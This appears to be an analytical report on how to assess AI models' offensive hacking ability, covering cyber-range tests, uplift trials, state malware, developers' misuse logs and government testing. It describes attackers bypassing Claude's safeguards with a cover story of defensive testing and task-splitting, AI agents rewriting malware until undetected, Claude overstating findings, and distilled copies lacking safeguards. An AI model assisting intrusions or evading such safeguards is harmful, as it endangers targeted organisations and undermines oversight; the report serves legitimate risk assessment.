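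Irregular has some of the only public evidence on evasion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts at its evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51 per cent, although the newer model was better in the other two categories. The whole suite has only 22 tasks, so few of them test evasion, but the results are a hint that models may be improving faster at breaking in than at evading detection.

The networks are also simpler than real ones. Zero Energy has no cloud services, employees or forgotten old servers, which gives the model fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI has tried a more realistic target, a test copy of its own research system. It gave a model an ordinary researcher's access and tested whether the model could read other people's data. Few organisations would let outsiders publish the results of such a test.

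### People with and without a model

Even a perfect range would measure only what a model does alone, and AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Some news coverage compared the model's fastest run, about five hours, with the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy, but AISI spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it.

The RAND trial, which AISI commissioned, is still the main public experiment that compares people with and without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI mainly gave them the basic skills or the confidence to get started. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences could be due to chance.

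A trial of that size could easily miss a real effect. If AI raised novices' completion rate from 20 to 38 per cent, the same 18-point gain that RAND saw on its easiest attack, a trial would need about 100 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. RAND's groups each had fewer than 80 people, not all of them novices. The trial was therefore too small to settle the question, and its statistically insignificant result gave little reason for reassurance.

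There is less evidence about experts. In EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), researchers watched 24 experts and 24 novices use language models for *reverse engineering*, working out what a program does from its machine code. When the model confidently pointed to a flaw that didn't exist, experts often pursued it and lost more time than they had gained elsewhere. This finding may already be out of date, because newer models can check their own findings.

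The most useful trial now would have professional intruders attack a defended network with and without an AI agent, and measure how long they take and how often they get caught. They may already succeed often without AI, in which case it would mostly help them work faster and avoid detection.

### What a secret test could repair

Keeping a test secret stops models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent saturation. The Astra models solved Zero Energy at the first opportunity, although no solution had been published.

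Tests lack defenders mostly because of money. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests with active defenders cost more, are harder to build and depend on the defenders' skill. A public institute can hire skilled defenders. Secrecy helps only if the defenders use detection methods that an agency doesn't want attackers to learn about.

Secrecy helps a good deal in making test targets realistic. A power company is more likely to share the layout of its control network if nobody will publish it, and an intelligence agency may know how foreign ministries set up their networks. The agency also knows which of its own operations were discovered and what gave them away, so it could estimate the risk of detection at each step, which public testers have to guess.

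Only an agency can run the human comparison for the top tier of attackers, by testing its own operators on the same simulated network with and without the model. It might not have 100 operators to spare for each group, but it could have each one attack similar networks both with and without the model, which takes fewer people. An agency has no advantage over RAND in running the comparison for amateurs and criminals.

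A secret test can also go wrong without outsiders finding out. AISI published its router mistake, so anyone can allow for it when reading the result. A classified report with the same mistake might go to ministers as proof that a model can break in from outside.

Agencies can contribute without making the whole test secret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review Zero Energy's security design before AISI used it. After the results came out, the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

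## State hacking as seen in captured malware and company reports

State hackers face real defenders, unlike the models in most public tests, and they sometimes leave tools behind. Private researchers take these tools apart, and security companies report on the campaigns that used them. Apart from leaks such as the Shadow Brokers', these analyses and reports are the main way outsiders learn how states hack.

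### From sample to analysis

Antivirus companies keep archives of suspicious files from their customers' computers. Anyone can also upload a file to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks it with dozens of antivirus programs. Sometimes a university passes on a sample. In 2011, a Budapest university laboratory alerted Symantec to the spying program described in *W32.Duqu* (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, 2012). Researchers can also be the victims. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky discovered an attack on iPhones by monitoring its own office Wi-Fi, according to its *Coruna* (2026).

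An analyst with a complete malware sample can usually work out which flaws it exploits, how its parts fit together and which security products its developers wanted to avoid. Shared code can link it to other tools. Dates inside the file help too, although developers can fake them.

A captured tool, like the leaked NSA ones, contains little trace of abandoned attempts or of the months its developers spent studying the target. Researchers also have no samples from operations that nobody noticed.

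### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, had been spreading for about a year when a Belarusian company reported it in June 2010. In its own Q&A, the Finnish firm F-Secure gave "Good question" as its answer to how Stuxnet could have spread for so long before it was reported.

In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) found that Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that Microsoft hadn't patched. Two of these were not entirely secret. Other malware had used one in November 2008, and a security magazine had published details of the other in April 2009, but nobody had made the connection in time to fix them.

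Each copy of Stuxnet also contained a record of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, Falliere and his colleagues traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. They could also tell how long the attackers took to infect a first victim after compiling a new version. The shortest time was 12 hours, and the median was 26 days. They had few samples from the first wave, though, so it may have been larger than it looked.

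Estimates of the effort behind Stuxnet were much less reliable. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), a post announcing the company's analysis, put the core team at five to ten people working for six months, or 2.5 to 5 person-years. That figure left out managers, testers and whoever built a copy of the target's equipment to practise on. F-Secure estimated more than ten person-years.

Three years later, Symantec's researchers found that the project was also much older than they had thought. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, described an earlier version that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. Its control servers dated from November 2005, so the project had probably begun more than three years before the version that Symantec estimated had taken six months to develop. The two versions differed enough to suggest separate groups of developers.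 Other versions existed, but nobody had recovered them.

In 2010 Symantec couldn't identify Stuxnet's target from its code. The malware sent numbers to addresses in an industrial controller, but the analysts couldn't tell whether an address belonged to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt, so the company publicly asked industrial engineers for help. An older version of Stuxnet made the target much clearer, because it looked for equipment labels and an arrangement of centrifuges that matched Natanz.

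That older version exploited no Microsoft flaws. It spread through project files for the plant's Siemens control software, and its developers knew how many centrifuges to expect at each stage of enrichment. An assessor who ranked the two versions by their Windows zero-days would rank this one lower, although it required extraordinary knowledge of the plant. Even with the code, McDonald and colleagues couldn't tell whether the malware had worked.

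Analysts also could not learn from the code how Stuxnet got into Natanz. In 2019 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited someone to help get it inside. Even if a model had written all of Stuxnet's code, its users would still have needed such a person.

### The Equation Group

In February 2015 Kaspersky published a report on hackers it called the Equation Group. The report did not name a country, but researchers widely identify the group with the NSA. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats the Equation Group as another name for Tailored Access Operations, Joyce's old unit, and says Kaspersky dated one of the group's tools to 2001.

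Kaspersky found that the group could rewrite the internal software of hard drives from a dozen makers, so an infection could survive even if the owner wiped the disk and reinstalled Windows. This required technical details that manufacturers don't normally publish, and the code contained no evidence of how the group had obtained them. One of the group's programs had exploited two flaws before Stuxnet did, which suggested that the group and Stuxnet's developers were the same or worked together.

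The company identified about 500 victims but thought there had been many more, because the tools could delete themselves. The report was therefore good evidence of the group's engineering but not of how much hacking it did.

### An iPhone kit that changed hands

The attack on Kaspersky's own phones, which the company named Operation Triangulation, became public in June 2023. The oldest traces dated from 2019. The attackers used four zero-days, including one that relied on a hardware feature Apple had never documented. Kaspersky couldn't explain how the attackers knew about that feature.

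Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) gave outsiders a much fuller view of a related case. It describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that formed five complete chains, which together covered versions of Apple's software from September 2019 to December 2023. Google first captured part of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer a suspected Russian spy group used it on Ukrainians. By the end of the year, thieves were using it on fake Chinese finance websites to steal cryptocurrency.

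Google obtained the whole exploit kit only after it reached thieves, who used it on many websites. In one place they had installed the developers' test version, which included the exploits' internal names. If the kit had stayed with careful users, outsiders might still have only fragments of it.

Kaspersky then compared Coruna's code with Triangulation's and found that one exploit was an updated version of one from the earlier attack. The kit's authors had also written two related exploits after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation. Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author had written Coruna's and Triangulation's exploits for the core of the phone's operating system.

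It is less certain who built the Coruna kit. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes an expert who told WIRED that the kit cost millions of dollars and resembled tools linked to the US government. He also quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of L3Harris, Trenchant's parent company, said Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) points to Peter Williams, who sold other Trenchant exploits to a Russian broker. Google says it is unclear how Coruna spread.

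Coruna affects the baseline for criminals as well as states. By late 2025, one group of thieves already had its five exploit chains for outdated iPhones. An AI model that could build equally good chains would therefore help that group little, though one that could build chains for the latest iPhone software would help it more.

### A sabotage tool from 2005

In April 2026 researchers at the American security company SentinelOne announced they had found a sabotage tool older than any known version of Stuxnet. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes how a hunch about Lua, a programming language that several advanced spying tools use, led them to search old malware collections for early examples. They found a Windows program from August 2005.

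Someone had uploaded the program to VirusTotal nearly a decade earlier, but only one antivirus engine flagged it, with limited confidence. A file path inside the program contained the name "fast16", which also appeared in the Shadow Brokers leak, in a list that helped NSA operators recognise other hackers' tools. The instruction beside the name was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

Fast16 altered the results of engineering software while leaving the software apparently intact. SentinelOne compared the tool's rules with old programs and found three likely targets, which were used for crash testing, building design and modelling water. SentinelOne couldn't identify everything the tool was meant to change.

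Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) then confirmed that the targets included two programs for simulating explosions. The tool interfered only when the simulated material reached the density of uranium inside an imploding nuclear weapon. Its rules covered up to ten versions of the software, so its developers had apparently followed the target's updates for years. They also seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have noticed strange results and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. This is plausible, but nobody outside knows what happened to the weapons programme.

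Antiy praised SentinelOne's technical work but called its publication American psychological warfare. It also fairly objected to the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, because preparations for Stuxnet had begun by 2005. Antiy's political reading of the partial evidence about targets is weaker. It took the building-design program, which is widely used in China, as a sign of a broader plan to undermine infrastructure, but Symantec's closer analysis points to nuclear weapons research instead.

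### Turning break-ins into named groups

Analysts at threat intelligence firms put break-ins that share servers, malware, methods or victims into one cluster, and may later connect the cluster to a known group or government. Google uses "UNC" and a number to label a cluster it hasn't yet tied to a known group. Other firms use their own names, so one group may have several.

A surveillance company's customer, suspected Russian spies and Chinese-speaking thieves all used Coruna, so grouping attacks by tool alone would have wrongly treated them as one attacker. The thieves' software used the word "lazarus", a common name for North Korean hackers, to generate web addresses, but Google placed the thieves in China.

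Shared code also has more than one possible explanation. Chien and colleagues concluded that Duqu came from Stuxnet's authors or from people with access to Stuxnet's source code. Investigators usually need other evidence, such as a hacker's careless use of a personal account, to choose between such explanations.

In February 2013 the American firm Mandiant published *APT1*, a report accusing Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. The report combined many kinds of evidence, including photographs of a building in Shanghai and details of individual hackers' online identities, and gave defenders more than 3,000 technical clues. It said the hackers had mostly got in through deceptive emails and stayed for an average of 356 days.

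Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had already exposed a Chinese spying campaign in 2009. Mandiant's report went further by tying years of commercial espionage to a particular unit, and gave governments public evidence they could discuss without revealing their own sources. In May 2014 the United States charged five of the unit's officers. The report also made Mandiant famous, which gave other firms a strong commercial reason to publish similar reports.

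### Counting zero-days used in attacks

Annual counts of zero-days are the closest outsiders can get to measuring how often advanced attackers use them. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a public patch was available. Google's figures were 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023.

The zero-day count measures flaws, and a single attack may use several. Phone zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, but Charrier and colleagues say that researchers recovered more complete exploit chains in 2025. Finding three flaws in an attack instead of one would raise the count by two without any increase in hacking.

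The published count also leaves out zero-days that nobody detected or disclosed. If attackers used 200 zero-days every year, and researchers discovered half of them one year and 39 per cent the next, the published count would fall from 100 to 78 even though attackers had used just as many. Google can't rule out a similar effect for web browsers, which accounted for less than a tenth of the 2025 total. Browser makers have improved their defences, but Google thinks attackers have also become better at hiding.

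Routers and security appliances are another weak spot, because most can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Google counted 14 zero-days in these devices and thinks the true number was higher. State spies also favoured these devices as targets.

Attribution is even less complete. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google linked 42 of the 90 zero-days to a kind of attacker. Commercial surveillance companies and their customers accounted for 18, overtaking traditional state spies for the first time. Google also attributed at least ten to Chinese state groups and nine to criminals. Attributing the other 48 could easily reverse the ranking of companies and states. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, but this is weak evidence that North Korea stopped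 using them.

### What companies leave out

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) tested whether commercial reports give a distorted picture of hacking. They collected 629 reports by security companies and 71 by independent research centres, all from 2009 to 2018. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13 per cent, discussed attacks on civil society, such as journalists, activists and charities, and 22 made such attacks their main subject.

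Those percentages don't prove bias by themselves, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The evidence on APT28, a Russian military hacking group, is stronger. Civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one of its campaigns and 36 per cent in another, yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society. Even at the 21 per cent share, a report covering ten targets drawn at random would have about a nine in ten chance of including at least one from civil society. Real reports don't sample targets at random, but the gap between nine in ten and 15 in 57 is too large to dismiss.

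Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute gaps in public reporting to the way security companies make money. Public reports advertise paid services, which charities can rarely afford. A researcher at one firm told them that a public report needs "something unique", such as a zero-day. Routine break-ins with stolen passwords may never be written up. This selection makes state hacking look more technically impressive than it usually is, which is a problem for anyone estimating a baseline.

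The companies' choice of which countries to blame was just as uneven. They attributed 40 campaigns against civil society, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only eight of the companies' reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, which many governments friendly to the West were buying.

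Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs, is one of those independent centres. It looks specifically for attacks on civil society, which the authors acknowledge is also a bias. But its cases show that real campaigns were missing from commercial reports.

Some of the gap has probably closed since 2018. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024), Microsoft ranked charities and think tanks as the second most frequent target of state hackers in 2023. Google now tracks surveillance companies in detail, but it did not name the company or government behind the first Coruna attacks it saw.

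Firms have good reasons to avoid naming friendly governments. They may depend on those governments for contracts, and publishing can interrupt an operation they would rather not stop. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Google had exposed 11 zero-days that a Western government was using against terrorists. Google had them patched anyway, but didn't publicly name the hackers.

Companies in rival countries can fill some of these gaps. The Russian firm Kaspersky, for example, exposed the Equation Group and Triangulation. But a firm sees most clearly where its own products run, and politics also affects where they run. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, so the company can now learn from fewer American computers.

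Symantec had a simpler version of this problem with Stuxnet. It was counting infections by monitoring traffic to the attackers' control servers. On 22 August 2010, new infections in Iran seemed to stop, probably because Iran had blocked that traffic.

### How late and how complete the record is

The time between an attack and its discovery varies widely. The first date in the table is the earliest known trace of the tool or campaign, so the real start may be earlier.

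| Tool or campaign | Earliest known trace | Researchers recognised it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast16 | 2005 | 2026 | About 21 years |
| Equation Group | 2001 | 2015 | About 14 years |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 | 2013 | Over 5 years |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | 2023 | About 4 years |
| Later Stuxnet | June 2009 | June 2010 | 1 year |
| Extortion of Oracle customers | July or August 2025 | September 2025 | 2 months or so |

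The Oracle case in Charrier and colleagues' review came to light quickly because the criminals emailed their victims to demand money, whereas spies have no reason to tell their victims they have been hacked.

Even these long gaps understate how long state tools stay secret, because the table includes only tools that have been found. Suppose an agency deployed 100 tools five years ago, and each year outsiders discover a tenth of those still secret. By now they have found about 41, half of them within a little over two years. Someone who saw only those 41 might conclude that tools typically stay secret for about two years, but at this rate outsiders take more than six years to find half of the original 100.

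For ordinary state groups, the public record is still a usable baseline. Security firms see the same groups repeatedly and can tell which methods they rely on, roughly how long they stay in a network, and how fast they start exploiting newly published flaws. Much of this information is a year or more old by the time it becomes public. An assessor should assume that typical operations are less sophisticated than the published ones, and get success rates from other sources.

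Captured malware and company reports show only the minimum that the most capable agencies can do. By 2005 somebody could corrupt a nuclear weapons simulation and keep pace with the target's software updates. A model that couldn't help with such work would be behind the best state hackers of 20 years ago, but one that could might still be well behind today's. Symantec says it doesn't know whether a modern version of fast16 exists.

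## What AI developers see in their logs and what agencies see by interception

When hackers use a commercial AI model, the company that runs it has records of much of their work, including failed attempts. These records are usually called *platform telemetry*. Intelligence agencies can watch some of the same hackers through *signals intelligence*, by intercepting their messages or breaking into their networks. Both sources can help analysts judge how much of a real attack an AI model carried out, which they can't determine from captured malware.

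### What a developer can see

The developer of a hosted model can record what users ask, what the model answers and which commands it runs for them. It may also have the email address, payment details and internet address behind an account. Automatic filters called *classifiers* flag suspicious requests, and investigators look for linked accounts. OpenAI (2025) describes judging patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges. OpenAI banned one cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. The link was unusually firm for at least one account, which someone had registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages.

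*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67 per cent) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it to move between machines inside a network. Researchers who see only finished malware could not have produced these figures. The low figure for work inside networks is hard to interpret, because attackers may have preferred to do that part themselves, and many may never have got into a network.

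Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The score adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who builds malware but never uses it can still score high. The rise therefore doesn't mean that attackers did more damage. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The sample also leaves out every attacker who hid well enough to avoid a ban.

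### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

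The operators ran Claude Code inside their own software, which split each attack into small jobs. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each job, such as scanning a server or trying a password, looked legitimate by itself. Claude mapped a target's systems, found a weakness and wrote an exploit. Once a person had approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People also decided whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to take. Nearly all the hacking tools were free ones that professional testers use.

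Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Activity peaked at several operations a second, too many for a person to have typed each instruction. This speed is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because a program written by the operators can also send requests quickly.

Anthropic gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. Claude accounted for at least 86 per cent of the working time in both. But an hour of scanning isn't equivalent to an hour of expert thought, and the person may have made the most important decision in those few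 minutes.

Claude often overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic could not see any checking they did outside Claude.

Security researchers complained that the report gave them almost nothing to verify. Anthropic didn't name the victims or set out its evidence that the Chinese state was responsible. It also published no *indicators of compromise*, the server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own records. Mandiant's *APT1* report had included thousands of them. Protecting the victims is a good reason to withhold their names, but not the addresses of the attackers' servers. Anthropic also suggested that the case probably reflected how attackers use leading models in general, though it admitted that it could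 see only how they used Claude.

### Newer cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several cases. One is a spying operation by Russian-speaking hackers against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. People still chose each target, but the hackers' AI agents checked whether security products could detect their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected.

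Others could see part of this operation. The hackers infected hotel guests by taking over the hotels' guest Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic could add how the hackers had built and run their tools. It also found its evidence consistent with public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group.

Developers' logs can show failed attacks, which victims' reports usually leave out. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, working alone, used Claude against 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them, or a third. Another hacker tried more than a dozen ways of getting access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

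Measuring uplift from a success rate requires the matching rate for similar activists without AI, which nobody has. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but has no control group. It also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so an operation can do serious harm even when AI's share of the work is small.

AI developers can sometimes identify hackers from the logs. Anthropic traced one Chinese-speaking group to Changsha and identified two members as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. One of the group's AI workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month. If even a few were real, students were doing work that RAND's scheme associates with much better-funded attackers.

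Google had no logs of the AI requests behind the criminal zero-day exploit it reported in May. Google Threat Intelligence Group relies on its work for hacked companies, its own research and records of how people use Gemini, Google's model. But it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, and it didn't identify the model they had used, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). Google could conclude that AI had helped, but it could not read the requests to find out how much of the work the model had done.

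The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered their use of it. The model may still have given them a flaw they could never have found themselves.

### What stays out of the logs

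A developer sees only what happens on its own service. If attackers switched to running open-weight models on their own computers, commercial developers would see less misuse even while AI-assisted attacks increased.

Attackers also divide their work between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that an attacker may use different models at different points in an operation. If one company's model writes the malware and another's writes the emails that deliver it, both companies may fail to recognise the attack.

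Stolen accounts make misuse harder to spot in the logs. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's paid AI account, so the requests were mixed in with those of genuine customers. Even a complete log may not show what a user intends. A request to try a password on a server looks the same whether it comes from a thief or from a tester the owner has hired, which is why GTG-1002's cover story worked for a while.

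Anthropic reports no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have hidden their activity better. Either way, its published cases are evidence of how people use weaker models.

The company also chooses which cases to publish, and says it picked the most notable ones, not typical ones. A story about a model that does the work of a team of spies is embarrassing because the safeguards failed for a time, but it also advertises the model and the company's vigilance. Those interests don't make the story false, but they are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

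### What interception can add

An agency that has broken into a foreign hacking unit's network can collect evidence whichever AI company the unit uses. It might read the order to attack a ministry before anyone types a prompt. It might also learn the operators' names, find a model running on the unit's own servers, or learn how many people the unit has and how long the same job took them before they had AI.

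Anthropic once got a similar view by accident. It found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi.

Interception has gaps too. An agency can't watch everyone, and it is more likely to have access to a rival army's networks than to a lone activist's laptop. Intercepted conversations can also mislead, because people exaggerate in private. An officer who has just spent a large budget on AI has a reason to tell a superior that it works well.

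Outsiders can seldom test what an agency learns this way, because publishing an intercepted message shows the target which channel to stop using. Governments therefore tend to release the judgement without the evidence. In 2025 the British minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" of AI's effect on cyberattacks, according to Tech Monitor. That year the NCSC judged that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would rely on commercial and open models. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from November 2026, combines classified intelligence, which readers cannot check, with industry, academic and open sources.

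### The agencies' public warnings

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They added that adversaries were already using AI to work faster, but gave no cases, figures or sources, so outsiders could not check the claims at the time.

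Software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That was still true on 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents might be coming (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The June warning now looks roughly right about the timing, though "months" was too vague to be easily proved wrong.

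The November announcement was more specific than the June one. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about attacks with *agentic offensive frameworks*. These frameworks let AI agents run hacking tools and were originally meant for testing defences. The NCSC said that attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, both of which are hard for AI developers to monitor. Artex was getting the most attention, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

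According to the NCSC, the frameworks are fast, thorough and cheap, but they exploit only familiar weaknesses and make so much noise that they are easy to detect. This evidence is useful because public tests mostly ignore how easy attacks are to detect. But it may make AI attacks look clumsier than they are, since quiet attacks go unreported.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale *distillation*, training their own models on the answers of American models without permission. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls their advisory the government's most detailed public account of the practice. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said that Moonshot had copied from 18 American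 models, and that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged such copying but didn't direct it.

AI companies' logs could support the claim about the 18 models, but a claim about what Beijing wanted requires other support, such as intercepted messages, informants or an inference from Chinese policy. CyberScoop doesn't report which of these the agencies had.

In the same month, Anthropic published its own figures, including more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July that it attributed to Alibaba. The two accounts may support each other less than they appear to, because Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities. If the agencies worked from Anthropic's logs, both accounts have the same source for that part.

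Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, affects hacking as well as trade. Anthropic found that the trained model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when few of those answers are about hacking. The copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and American developers' logs don't record what people do with it when they run it privately. An outsider would probably have to spy on a Chinese intelligence unit to learn how it uses such a copy.

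### How much of an attack the AI did

The 2025 espionage campaign is a good case for comparing developers' logs with agencies' interception, because Anthropic estimated what share of the work the AI did. The last column of the table is hypothetical, since no agency has published what it knows about the campaign.

| Part of the operation | What Claude's logs contain | What an agency inside the group's network might find |
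|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The targets that operators entered | Who gave the orders, and why |
| Building the attack software | Any parts that Claude helped with | The staff and time it took |
| Breaking in and moving around | The jobs that operators gave Claude | Work done by hand or with other models |
| Checking results | Corrections sent to Claude | Hours spent checking elsewhere |
| Using the stolen data | Claude's sorting and summaries | Whether anyone important read it |

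Work outside the logs could greatly change the estimate of how much AI did. Suppose the logs cover the equivalent of 100 hours of work, of which Claude did 85, and building the software and checking results took another 60 hours outside the logs. Anthropic would have seen the same thing whether people or a model on the group's own servers did that extra work. AI did 53 per cent of the whole operation if people did it, and 91 per cent if the model did.

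An agency relying on interception could be wrong too. It might read a message in which an operator tells a colleague that the team "used AI" against a ministry, and be unable to tell whether the model ran the attack or translated an email. Someone reading Claude's logs would find out in minutes.

A model could do 90 per cent of an attack that the group would have carried out just as well by hand, so even an accurate figure for the model's share of the work doesn't measure uplift. An agency that had watched the group for years might know what it could do without the model. Suppose 20 operators used to attack ten organisations a month and now attack 30. They might have achieved that increase with better conventional tools or by picking easier victims. The developer could check its logs to see whether its model did the extra work, and the agency could judge whether the new targets were as hard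 as the old ones.

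## Secret testing of AI models by US security agencies

Interception can help an agency judge how hackers use the AI models they already have, but judging a model that its developer hasn't released requires testing it. In the United States, a civilian centre in the Commerce Department took on this testing in 2024, and since June 2026 the NSA has had the deciding role where hacking is concerned.

### Who tests what

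The civilian centre for this testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to work with it, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

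CAISI runs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* in November 2024, included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. They jointly develop tests and carry out *red-team exercises*, in which testers play the attacker. So NSA staff were already contributing to a civilian-led programme 18 months before the president gave the agency a larger role.

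The NSA also has its own AI centre, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced in 2023. According to Axios' *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023), its purpose is to protect AI systems from hacking and theft. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* still describes the same purpose. Protecting models is different from measuring how well they hack, and it isn't clear whether this centre or another part of the agency runs the classified tests.

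The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), both apparently in October 2026. President Trump had ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gives agencies no date for switching and keeps the existing legal definition, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The changes don't seem to have altered what either centre does.

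NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the civilian centre leads "unclassified evaluations" and works with the intelligence agencies on methods. The centre still publishes some results, despite reports in June that the government had told it to stop. Its recent assessments include those of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and it is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift (NIST). Outsiders can therefore read the government's assessments of several Chinese models but not the NSA's scores for the leading American ones, so they can't compare the two.

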